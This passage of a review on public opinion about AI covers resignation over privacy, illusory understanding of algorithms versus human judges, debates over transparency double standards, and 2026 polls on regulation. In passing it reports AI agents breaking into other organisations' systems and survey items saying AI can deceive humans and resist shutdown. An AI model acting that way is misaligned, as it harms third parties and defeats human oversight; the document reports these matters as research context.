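Draper suggested in the *Policy & Internet* interview that feeling powerless could discourage individual and collective action on privacy. In the journal version of the 2022 survey, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) warn that the more people accept the collection of their data, the more normal it will seem, and that a later generation may not complain when police and governments adopt marketers' techniques.

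The rival claim is that people who give up on protecting themselves want the state to protect them, much as people who cannot test their own drinking water want the government to do it. The American figures fit this claim better than the idea that people generally lose interest in regulation, but the British activists wanted limits on surveillance and still left the work to others. Resignation might therefore make people less likely to act on their wishes without changing those wishes.

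Turow and colleagues' existing data could settle part of the question. If more than 79% of resigned respondents called regulation urgent, they wanted it more than the others did. However, wanting control is part of the definition of resignation, and the 9% or so of the sample who did not say they wanted control have little reason to want regulation. Including them among the non-resigned would make resigned people look keen on regulation even if powerlessness had no effect. It would be fairer to compare the 74% who want control and feel they have little with the 17% or so who want control and do not feel that way. Researchers should also allow for education, since educated people are more often resigned and may differ in their politics for other reasons. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 American adults in May 2023, which asked how people think about and manage their privacy online, is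 another possible source.

New surveys should ask separately whether people think that they themselves, citizens acting together, or a government could change how companies use AI. If the rival claim is right, support for rules should be strongest among people who think a government could do this but they themselves could not. People who think neither could are much more likely to be passive. There may be many of them, because Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reports that Americans and Britons do not trust governments to implement AI regulation effectively on their own. Southeast Asia would be a useful comparison, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that people there trust their own governments the most to regulate AI. Resigned people there should turn to the state more readily than those in Europe or North America.

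Researchers need to measure actions that take effort or money, such as contacting a representative or giving part of their survey payment to a campaign. Following the same people for several years would help show whether resignation comes before inaction or after a failed attempt to change something.

An experiment could go further by randomly assigning participants to read different messages. One group would read that privacy settings and careful prompts make little difference, another that no government can change the course of AI, and a third something unrelated. Participants could then separately choose whether to request an explanation, support inspections by a regulator, and sign a petition for a ban. If the message about privacy settings increased support for inspections and a ban while the message about governments reduced it, both claims would be partly right, each about a different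 belief.

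## How much people think they understand

While some people think no one can understand AI, many others have a definite but wrong idea of how it works. This false confidence might reduce demand for explanation and oversight.

### Wrong beliefs in surveys

Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, measured misconceptions about media algorithms, such as those that recommend content, in the Netherlands in the summer of 2019. They asked a representative sample of 2,106 people whether each of five statements about these algorithms was true or false. The researchers considered all five false.

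| Statement | Answered "true" | Least educated group | Most educated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms are free of human influence | 54% | 63% | 44% |
| Algorithms are always neutral and unbiased | 53% | 68% | 31% |
| Algorithms can solve every problem in society | 44% | 59% | 21% |
| Algorithms reason as critically and intelligently as humans | 54% | 65% | 39% |
| Algorithms will replace human workers in the media | 64% | 71% | 53% |

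The Dutch respondents got an average of 2.3 of the five statements wrong, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. (The percentages in the table add up to a higher average of 2.7, perhaps because they leave out people who did not answer.) But guessing would not produce such large differences between education groups, so many people were not guessing.

Others may have agreed with whatever they read, which is common in surveys. Because all five statements were false, this would have made them look misinformed. Of the people who got all five wrong, 74% said they had no source of information about algorithms, compared with 20% of those who got all five right. It seems unlikely that most of the people who got all five wrong held firm opinions on every statement.

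The survey is also dated. Its statement about media workers is a prediction, and Zarouali and colleagues accepted that it might come true. Its statement about reasoning is no longer plainly false either, because AI systems now outperform most people on many reasoning tasks.

The beliefs about human influence and neutrality matter most for oversight. People who think no human influences an algorithm will see nobody to hold responsible for its results, and those who think it is always neutral will see no need to check it for bias. Zarouali and colleagues worry that misconceptions could leave governments with a "misguided lack of trust" in algorithms. But someone who believes that algorithms are unbiased and can solve every problem in society is more likely to trust them too much than too little.

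More recently, in August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a policy organisation, asked 2,301 American adults what happens when someone puts a question to a tool like ChatGPT. *Americans Have Mixed Views of AI and an Appetite for Regulation* reports that 45% thought the tool looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If respondents could choose only one answer, about two-thirds chose one of these two.

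A chatbot composes its answer piece by piece, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. The belief that it looks answers up in a database is the more understandable mistake, because many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The students who used Copilot had thought of it as a search engine for much the same reason. But a chatbot that searches still writes the answer itself, and can get it wrong even when its sources are right.

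People who think ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database or follows a script of prewritten responses believe it is much less opaque than it is. Someone can find and correct a database entry, and an inspector could read a script from beginning to end. A person who believes in the script might support inspections and expect them to be easy. They might also suspect that somebody at the company wrote any offensive answer on purpose.

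A wrong answer in a survey doesn't necessarily show overconfidence, since some people know they are guessing. But there are signs that self-rated knowledge is a poor guide to actual knowledge. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans who called their own knowledge of AI advanced or expert tended to have views on regulating it similar to those of people who scored poorly on a test. This doesn't prove that the two groups are equally ignorant, but their views would probably differ more if most of the self-declared experts were right about their own knowledge.

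People look better informed when they can answer in their own words. The German and American social media users in *What is an algorithm?* generally understood that algorithms work automatically, though they did not see themselves as playing an active part. Knowing that algorithms work automatically is a much easier standard to meet than the Dutch one, and someone could meet it and still believe in the database.

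### A test for illusory understanding

People tend to think they understand a process until they are asked to explain it step by step. Many feel that they know how a zip works, for example, but get stuck after saying that the teeth lock together. Psychologists have called this the illusion of explanatory depth since 2002, and they can use it to measure false confidence without true-or-false questions.

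In the test, participants rate how well they understand something, try to explain it in detail, and then rate their understanding again. If the second rating is lower, the drop measures the size of the illusion. The researcher doesn't need to know how the process really works, so the test can be used for systems that companies keep secret.

*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi et al., 2022) used this test to compare how well people think they understand decisions made by humans and by algorithms. The 400 participants in Experiment 2, recruited from MTurk, a website for small paid tasks, read about parole decisions. Some read that a judge assesses a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and others read that an algorithm does. They rated their understanding of the process from 1 ("do not understand at all") to 7 ("completely understand"). Then they explained it step by step, writing "GAP" wherever they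 did not know something, and rated their understanding again.

The researchers had first told half of the participants that predicting reoffending is rather easy and that ordinary people are pretty good at it. In this half, average perceived understanding fell by 1.38 points for the judge (from 4.64 to 3.26) and by 0.73 points for the algorithm (from 3.96 to 3.23). These participants initially thought they understood the judge better, by 0.68 points, but the gap shrank to 0.03.

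One weakness of the method is that the second question began by suggesting that participants might have changed their minds, which may have prompted some of them to lower their ratings. This would not explain why ratings fell further for judges than for algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues also ran a version in which some people gave their only rating after attempting an explanation. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) reports that these people gave lower ratings than those who had not tried to explain anything, and that the difference was again larger for human experts.

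The test still measures how well people feel they understand, and a lower rating is not necessarily more accurate. Someone who knows a fair amount about parole hearings might struggle to write it down on a website for small tasks and wrongly conclude that they know very little.

### Why judges seem easier to understand

Bonezzi and colleagues' explanation is that people use themselves as a model. They imagine how they would decide whether a prisoner was dangerous, assume that a judge does something similar, and mistake this for knowledge of what judges do. They are less likely to do this with an algorithm because they don't see it as similar to themselves.

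The researchers tested this idea in two ways. The first used the message about how easy it is to predict reoffending, which half of the participants in Experiment 2 read. The other half read that the task is very difficult and that ordinary people are very bad at it. If people project their own reasoning onto judges, lowering their confidence in that reasoning should also make judges seem harder to understand, but should have little effect on how well they think they understand an algorithm.

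In Experiment 3, another 400 people read about a radiologist or an algorithm that examines scans for osteoarthritis, a disease of the joints. Some first had to write about how they fundamentally differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. The table gives the average ratings in both experiments. The falls in ratings are calculated from rounded averages, so two of them differ from the published figures by 0.01.

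| Condition | Decision-maker | Before explaining | After explaining | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, told that prediction is easy | Judge | 4.64 | 3.26 | 1.38 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.23 | 0.73 |
| Parole, told that prediction is difficult | Judge | 3.76 | 3.29 | 0.47 |
| | Algorithm | 3.99 | 3.08 | 0.91 |
| Diagnosis, control group | Radiologist | 4.17 | 3.11 | 1.06 |
| | Algorithm | 3.23 | 2.72 | 0.51 |
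| Diagnosis, wrote about differences | Radiologist | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| | Algorithm | 3.51 | 2.86 | 0.65 |

Both results fit the explanation. The message that prediction is difficult lowered people's initial understanding of the judge by 0.88 points and left their understanding of the algorithm almost unchanged. Writing about differences lowered people's initial understanding of the radiologist by 0.92 points and did not significantly change their understanding of the algorithm.

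The parole experiment is the more convincing of the two. People who list how they differ from a radiologist will probably mention that the radiologist went to medical school. That would remind them how little they know about reading scans, which could lower their rating even if they had never projected anything onto anyone. The effect of the parole message is harder to explain away, because the message was about the task and the abilities of ordinary people, and a task that is hard for a judge should seem hard for an algorithm too.

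The table also shows that the illusion was larger for humans only in some conditions. When people had heard that prediction was difficult, or had thought about how a radiologist differed from them, the illusion was somewhat larger for the algorithm, though not significantly. The control group in the diagnosis experiment is probably the best guide to what people think without prompting, since everyone in the parole experiment had read one of two messages. In that group, the illusion was about twice as large for the radiologist as for the algorithm.

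### Asking more of algorithms

People also expect more explanation from machines than from humans. In three further experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues, labelled A to C, about 200 people each read about a decision made by either a human or an algorithm. They then rated how strongly they agreed that the decision-maker should have to explain exactly what information it considered and how it weighted that information, and whether it would be acceptable not to explain. The scores below combine these ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

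| Decision | Algorithm | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing a car thief | 5.79 | 5.17 | 0.62 |
| Screening job applicants by video | 5.66 | 4.73 | 0.93 |
| Diagnosing from medical scans | 5.77 | 5.43 | 0.34 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but people demanded a good deal of explanation from humans too. The score for a radiologist, 5.43, is much closer to the score for a diagnostic algorithm than to the middle of the scale. Participants also didn't have to give anything up to ask for more explanation.

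Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that opaque human decisions worry people less than opaque algorithmic ones partly because people have an illusion of understanding other humans. This is plausible, but Experiments A to C did not measure how well people thought they understood the decision, so they cannot show that this illusion caused the difference. People may have had other reasons. Young points out that judges reach their position through a long and competitive career, which implies that their decisions are sound even if they never explain them. An algorithm with a published record of good decisions might reassure people in the same way.

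Experiment 4 came closer to linking understanding with an attitude, but it measured trust rather than demand for transparency. In it, 300 people imagined that they had applied for a job and failed a video screening. Those whose video had gone to a recruiter rated their understanding of the process at 5.61 and their trust in the decision at 4.05. Those whose video had gone to an algorithm gave ratings of 4.09 and 2.88. A third group thought about how they differed from the recruiter before answering, and their ratings for both understanding (4.58) and trust (3.63) fell between those of the other two groups.

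Differences in understanding were estimated to account for a little over a third of the gap in trust between the recruiter and the algorithm. This doesn't establish that understanding causes trust, because a study can't change people's sense of understanding without changing anything else, and people who already trust recruiters may be readier to say that they understand them. It makes sense that understanding didn't account for most of the gap, since people who are confident that they know how an algorithm screens applicants may dislike it for that reason.

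In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) reported five experiments with 2,699 participants. They found that people overestimated how well they understood the way human doctors make decisions. As a result, people believed they understood doctors better than algorithms and were more reluctant to use an algorithm. Brief explanations of how an algorithm worked increased both people's feeling of understanding and their willingness to use it.

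They then tested this outside the laboratory with Google advertisements for an app that checks photographs of moles for signs of skin cancer. One version said that an algorithm would check whether moles were cancerous. The other added that the algorithm compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. Google displayed the advertisements 14,013 times in total, and people clicked on the more detailed version 6.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the other.

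That is a large effect for a few extra words, and it comes from people who were looking for something and did not know they were in a study. It does not establish that they clicked because they felt they understood the algorithm. The detailed version also sounds more like a serious medical product, and it describes what the app looks at, which is useful even to people who do not care about algorithms. Nor does a click show that someone would rely on the app's assessment of a mole.

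This remedy for distrust is uncomfortable. Cadario and colleagues made people feel they understood the algorithm better, but someone who has read that it compares shape, size and colour still has no idea when it fails. It might be better for patients to realise how little they understand about doctors. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing one could read an explanation can be enough to create a false sense of understanding.

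### False confidence about humans and about AI

The surveys and the experiments are both about people who think they know more than they do, but the surveys found false beliefs about AI itself, while the experiments found that people overestimate their understanding of humans more than their understanding of algorithms. The experiments therefore offer little support for the idea that people neglect the oversight of AI because they overestimate how well they understand it. If anything, participants' relative modesty about algorithms went together with stronger demands for explanation.

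The findings are compatible, though. The illusion of understanding was smaller for algorithms but still present, since people's ratings of how well they understood algorithms fell in every condition of Experiments 2 and 3. People can also be modest about how much they understand and still be wrong about how a system works. For example, someone who rates their understanding of ChatGPT at three out of seven may still picture it as a database.

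Few participants can have had much experience with an algorithm that assesses prisoners, but much of the public has used a chatbot, and chatbots write like people. If the illusion comes from projecting one's own reasoning onto something that seems similar, it should be larger for a chatbot that discusses a case in fluent sentences than for a risk score. Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments predate ChatGPT and included nothing like it. An inexpensive test would be to repeat Experiment 3 with a chatbot that introduces itself by name, and with the same model behind a plain form that returns a number.

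The idea that chatbots look up answers in a database probably came from search engines. Projection would not explain it, since people do not answer questions by looking up stored replies in their own heads. People may therefore be falsely confident that they understand chatbots either because chatbots resemble people or because they resemble older software, and correcting one mistake could encourage the other. For instance, telling people that a chatbot does not look up its answers might lead some to conclude that it thinks the way they do.

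### The double-standard argument

If people demand more explanation from machines partly because they overestimate how well they understand humans, the extra demand may be unfair. Philosophers had made this argument before the experiments. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) suspected that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-making is.

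Their case begins with how opaque humans are. A loan officer may form a view of an applicant within seconds, based on clothes and grooming, and then give respectable financial reasons for it. Judges can decide what outcome would be fair and look for a precedent afterwards. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was telling the truth. In all these cases people can give reasons, but those reasons may have little to do with how they reached the decision, and they may not realise this.

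In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Most did not notice and sincerely explained why they had chosen it.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations, but they object to demands for an account of a system's inner workings. In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI wrote that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks for some purposes. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human officials have never had to meet such a standard, and that enforcing it would keep the best systems out of the areas where they could do the most good.

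One proposal is that machines should give the kind of explanation that people give. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three levels of explaining behaviour. The physical level deals with matter and forces, the design level with how the parts work together, and the intentional stance with beliefs and desires. To explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday night, it is enough to say that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. A complete description of her neurons would be less useful, even if it were available.

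The equivalent for an algorithm would be to tell people which factors counted for or against them, or what would have changed the result. In one of Zerilli and colleagues' examples, a driver learns that they would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. The Court of Justice later suggested the same kind of explanation in CK's case. Zerilli and colleagues argue that the strictness of the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a human or a machine decides.

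The experiments support Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion about what people believe. They don't show which standard is right, because a demand can be reasonable even if many people make it for a bad reason. They also don't show how people should resolve the inconsistency. Someone who discovers that they never understood judges could accept less explanation from algorithms or, just as sensibly, demand more from judges.

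Zerilli and colleagues also allow an exception. They think a double standard would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because there would be little reason to use it if it were no better than a human. Bonezzi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, warning that stricter transparency standards for more accurate algorithms could harm society. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Zerilli and colleagues were thinking mainly of higher standards for accuracy and fairness, and doubted that machines had greater potential for transparency. Young adds that the public would need clear evidence of superior accuracy in each field before Bonezzi and colleagues' warning could carry much weight.

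### Reasons to expect more of machines

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the aircraft's automatic stability system the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. One could say that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it. Zerilli and colleagues prefer this sort of explanation, but it leaves out the fact investigators most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

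Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that a person's inner workings can matter too. When a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the behaviour better than any supposed intention. But it is usually impossible to trace a person's decision through their brain, whereas engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm's design. That control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think it justifies holding algorithms to a higher standard by default.

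The example is a good one, but it is limited evidence about the public's demands. Engineers and safety regulators needed the details of the stability system, but a passenger would have gained nothing from them before boarding. The case therefore supports deep inspection as part of oversight and has little bearing on what a company should tell a customer. It also doesn't help much with neural networks, because the fault was in a design that engineers could understand once they looked, whereas a network's billions of weights can all be inspected and still mean nothing to the inspector.

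In their other argument, Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine one such network, which recognises dogs in pictures from 1,200 pixel values. It might rely on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's, multiplied by further terms. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity, so the network doesn't have reasons like Mary's. Software can produce an approximate explanation in everyday language, but no one can be sure that it matches what the network does. They conclude that these systems can be explained only in terms of their design.

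If nobody can interpret the quantity, neither a made-up reason nor a description of the design would explain the decision, and it may be better to keep the system out of important decisions. That premise has also become less secure since 2021, because specialists can now interpret some of the activity inside large models.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that opaque AI may be at least as transparent as humans, but argues that this would not make calls for more transparency mistaken, because the hidden part of human thinking is less dangerous. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are relatively stable and alike, while AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would choose to do, however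 obscure their motives. A more ordinary worry is that an algorithm could discriminate in ways that nobody looks for because nobody has seen them before.

Hill overstates how safe human opacity is, given how much cruelty and injustice people have caused for reasons they did not fully understand. The point about familiarity is stronger, because appeals, juries and rules on conflicts of interest come from long experience of how human judgment goes wrong, and nobody has comparable experience with a hiring model released last month.

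This argument also makes the projection that Bonezzi and colleagues studied look more reasonable. People can be good at anticipating a result without being able to explain the process, so using oneself as a model of a judge may be a tolerable way to predict roughly what the judge will do, even though it is a bad way to learn the steps the judge follows. If so, some of the extra demand on machines is a sensible response to a real difference, even when the people making it would give the wrong reason.

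The reasons people give for a decision can also become more accurate afterwards. When Johansson and colleagues' participants chose between the same faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience is under similar pressure to apply that standard to the next applicant, because colleagues will notice if she doesn't. Software that explains another system's decision normally has no effect on how that system decides the next case. This is an advantage of human explanations, but it doesn't help the first applicant if the recruiter's real reason was different.

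The two sides disagree less than the phrase "double standard" suggests. Zerilli's later *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* argues that explanations in terms of reasons will often be enough, and discusses when deeper ones are necessary. On this view, a customer could receive a short list of reasons and an inspector could examine the design.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that people should mainly demand the reasons a decision is correct, because fairness, trust and the ability to contest the decision depend more on understanding those reasons than on knowing how an algorithm reached it. It would have been easier for CK, for example, to dispute a claim that she couldn't afford €10 a month than to dispute a formula. But a decision can be justified and still have an unacceptable cause. If a system marked people down for their ethnicity, but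 their incomes were low enough to justify a refusal anyway, an applicant given only the justification would not find out about the discrimination.

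## Do beliefs about AI predict support for regulation?

The evidence on whether beliefs about AI affect support for regulation is mostly indirect. Interviewers rarely asked about regulation, and the experiments on judges and algorithms measured demand for explanations rather than for regulation. Several surveys have asked the same people about their beliefs and about regulation, but most people favour regulation whatever they believe, which leaves little disagreement for beliefs to explain.

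### Demand in 2026

The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half felt the same about promoting innovation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not end it, although most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

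A truck driver sounded resigned in an Associated Press interview about the AP-NORC poll, saying of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

During 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Demand for regulation rose only slightly afterwards, if at all. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation in October 2026, up six points from December 2025. Two polls of ordinary size can differ by three or four points by chance, so the true rise could be much smaller. Other events in those ten months could also have contributed to it, such as AI company leaders calling for a slowdown and data centres becoming an issue in the midterm elections.

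Demand was also high before most of the disclosures. In February and March, 65% of Americans surveyed for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) thought the government had done too little. This figure and AP-NORC's 64% in September do not show that opinion stayed the same, because the Annenberg question was about how much the government had done and the AP-NORC question was about how fast AI was developing.

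### Choosing between proposals

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Participants rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint.

Because agreeing with that statement required no trade-offs, the researchers also ran a conjoint experiment. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (strengthening people's safety or technological innovation), their source (governments or technology firms) and their scope (national or international). Participants chose one proposal from each pair and then rated both.

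Proposals for safety won about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps for the other two features were about three points each. The 12-point gap understates how often people preferred safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in roughly 43% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, people must have picked safety about 61% of the time, so about two in five choices still went to innovation. The ratings differed even less, by about 0.2 points out of seven, and innovation proposals also scored above the midpoint, so people preferred safety but didn't object to innovation.

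Some participants were probably paying little attention. About 39% failed a check that told them to ignore a question about news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". People also chose the first proposal 56% of the time. Neither problem explains the preference for safety, because both kinds of proposal appeared equally often in each position, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

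The table shows the results by country. The last three columns show how much each feature changed a proposal's chance of winning, in percentage points. A negative number means the feature lowered that chance.

| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
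| United States | 5.40 | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

Chinese participants agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but their preference for safety was the weakest and was not statistically significant. These results are compatible because someone can want the state to regulate AI in order to develop it faster. The standard poll question, which asks whether AI needs regulation or more of it, is therefore a poor measure of whether people want AI restrained.

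The same pattern appears within countries. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The better-off group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, even though people with more education and income generally agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation.

### Perceived risk and unpredictability

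Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether AI was more of an opportunity or a risk for society. After controlling for country, age, education, income, politics, trust and knowledge, people who saw a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the regulation question than people who saw an opportunity. This gap is about as large as the one between the most and least educated (0.66) or the highest and lowest earners (0.62). The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so its result is a little less reliable than the experiment's.

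The people who agreed least that AI requires regulation were those who saw it as neither an opportunity nor a risk. They scored 0.21 points below the optimists, so worry can't fully explain support for regulation. People who care about AI, whether hopeful or worried, may be more likely to think it needs rules, or people who choose the middle of one scale may also choose the middle of the next.

The researchers also asked how predictable AI's consequences for society were. People who found them unpredictable were very slightly less keen on regulation, with a correlation of −0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a sense that nobody knows what AI will do made people want regulation. The correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was also tiny, at 0.11. Both figures pool all seven countries, which can hide relationships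 within each country. Chinese respondents, for example, were unusually optimistic about AI but strongly agreed that it requires regulation, which lowers the overall correlation with risk.

The attitude most strongly correlated with support for regulation was agreement that one's country should work with others on global problems even if it loses some sovereignty (0.23). Perhaps people who believe in international cooperation also believe in rules. But this question came right after the one about regulation and used the same agree-disagree scale, so some of the correlation may come from people who agree with most statements.

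The conjoint experiment avoids this problem because respondents had to choose between two proposals and could not agree with both. In the experiment, people who found AI's consequences unpredictable did prefer safety over innovation more strongly than people who found them predictable, as Lundgren and Tallberg had expected before collecting the data. The same was true of people who saw AI as a risk and people who expected it to affect them badly. However, people who found AI unpredictable were also somewhat more likely to find it risky, and the comparison did not separate the two beliefs.

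Opacity also differs from having unpredictable consequences for society. Engineers understood how early cars worked but did not foresee how cars would change cities. Conversely, an applicant may have no idea how her credit score is calculated but know exactly what will happen to her if it is low.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's results fit the idea that people's outlook on AI matters more when the question is more specific. Among Americans who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The share was 57% among those who expected equally good and bad effects, and 43% among those who expected a very positive impact. That 40-point range is large, but few people even in the most optimistic group can have thought the government had done too much, since 53% of them thought it had done about the right amount.

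### Knowing about AI and claiming to know

In the seven-country survey, people with high knowledge of AI scored 0.26 points higher than everyone else on whether AI requires regulation, after adjusting for education and the other characteristics. The survey tested participants' knowledge rather than asking them to rate their own. They had to identify unlocking a phone by face recognition as an application of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes, or convincing synthetic videos, as a feared consequence of AI. Only the roughly 23% who got all three right counted as having high knowledge.

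The test was very easy in one sense, because the wrong answers included an electric pencil sharpener and the reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles. It measures whether people have followed the news about AI. Many Americans told the Searchlight Institute that ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database, and somebody who believes this could still get full marks. The test therefore can't show whether understanding how AI works makes people want more regulation. In the experiment, high scorers didn't want stricter rules than other people did. They favoured governments over technology firms more strongly, but their preference for safety over innovation was about the same.

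A harder test, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), produced a different result. This survey for the Future of Life Institute, conducted in autumn 2025, asked 2,000 American adults which of various things AI could already do and scored their answers out of 16. Most people knew that AI could recommend films and that it could not feel genuine emotions, but just under half knew that it could deceive humans, and fewer knew that it could act to stop people from shutting it down.

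The survey then described "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across many tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best humans at almost everything. The table compares people's views by test score.

| | High score (12–16) | Moderate score (8–11) | Low score (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Expert-level AI: never develop it, or only once it is safe and controllable | 71% | 58% | 45% |
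| Expert-level AI: develop it as a normal business or as fast as possible | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| Superhuman AI: never develop it, or only once it is safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Superhuman AI: develop it as a normal business or as fast as possible | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

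High scorers were much more cautious than low scorers, but people who rated their own knowledge highly were not. Among those who called their knowledge advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, compared with 39% of low scorers. Bryson Gillette concluded, mainly from this comparison, that these two groups have similar views.

Self-described experts were less hostile to regulation than the 46% figure suggests. Respondents judged several approaches separately, and the three most popular among self-described experts were all forms of regulation, led by regulating AI like pharmaceuticals. Some of these respondents must either have seen no conflict between strict rules and unrestricted development or have agreed with most of the options. Low scorers' answers are just as puzzling, because an immediate pause until AI is proven safe was their second most popular approach,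 yet 39% supported no restrictions at all.

One objection to the survey is that its sponsor campaigns on the dangers of AI. Respondents read that many AI researchers expect superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI rapidly, perhaps within weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks", although the description also mentioned enormous benefits. They then assessed lists of benefits and risks. The category for cautious people is also very broad, since it combines those who never want the technology with those who hold the less radical view that somebody should first check that it is safe.

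These choices probably raised the overall level of concern, so the totals deserve some scepticism. They are less likely to explain the difference between high and low scorers, because both groups read the same text. The text could still have widened the gap if high scorers read the warnings more carefully.

The second objection is more serious. The test gives one mark each for believing that AI can already deceive people and that it can already resist being shut down. Those answers may well be right, but an anxious person is likely to give them without knowing anything about the evidence. The score therefore partly measures worry, and worried people unsurprisingly want stricter rules. The two marks are enough to lift somebody from 10 out of 16, in the middle group, to 12, in the top one. A weaker version of this objection applies to the question about deepfakes in Lundgren and Tallberg's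 test, though someone could get it right just by ruling out the magnetic poles.

High scorers on the test were more likely than low scorers to see curing diseases as a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and more likely to value wider access to education and healthcare (80% to 61%). This suggests that the test did not measure only worry, which should have made high scorers less enthusiastic about what AI could do for people. Perhaps they had thought more about the subject and found more of the arguments on both sides persuasive. The pollsters could largely settle the matter by rescoring the test without the questions about deception and shutdown and checking whether the gap remains.

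Comparing people with similar backgrounds would also help, because some of the difference between the groups may have nothing to do with knowledge of AI. High scorers were older, richer and better educated than low scorers. About 47% of high scorers were at least 55, and 78% of low scorers had no college degree.

The comparison also doesn't show that the self-described experts were overconfident. People who worked in AI or machine learning were the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%, followed by the self-described experts, and then by tech workers and daily users of AI tools, at 39% each. These groups surely overlap, and some of their members must have known a lot about AI. A person who works with AI every day may support its development because of their job or because they like the product. If so, self-rated knowledge partly measures enthusiasm, just as the test partly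 measures worry.

### Thinking oneself more capable than others

A survey about ChatGPT shows in more detail how confidence might reduce demand for regulation. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, asked 1,004 Americans to compare themselves with other people. Respondents tended to think that they would benefit more from ChatGPT than others would, and that they were better able to use it critically, ethically and efficiently.

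The more capable people considered themselves relative to others, the less they supported government regulation of ChatGPT and the more they supported teaching people how to use such tools. The lower support for regulation is slightly surprising, because someone who thinks other people use ChatGPT badly might want rules that protect them. The support for teaching makes sense if these respondents thought the problem was other people's lack of skill and not the product.

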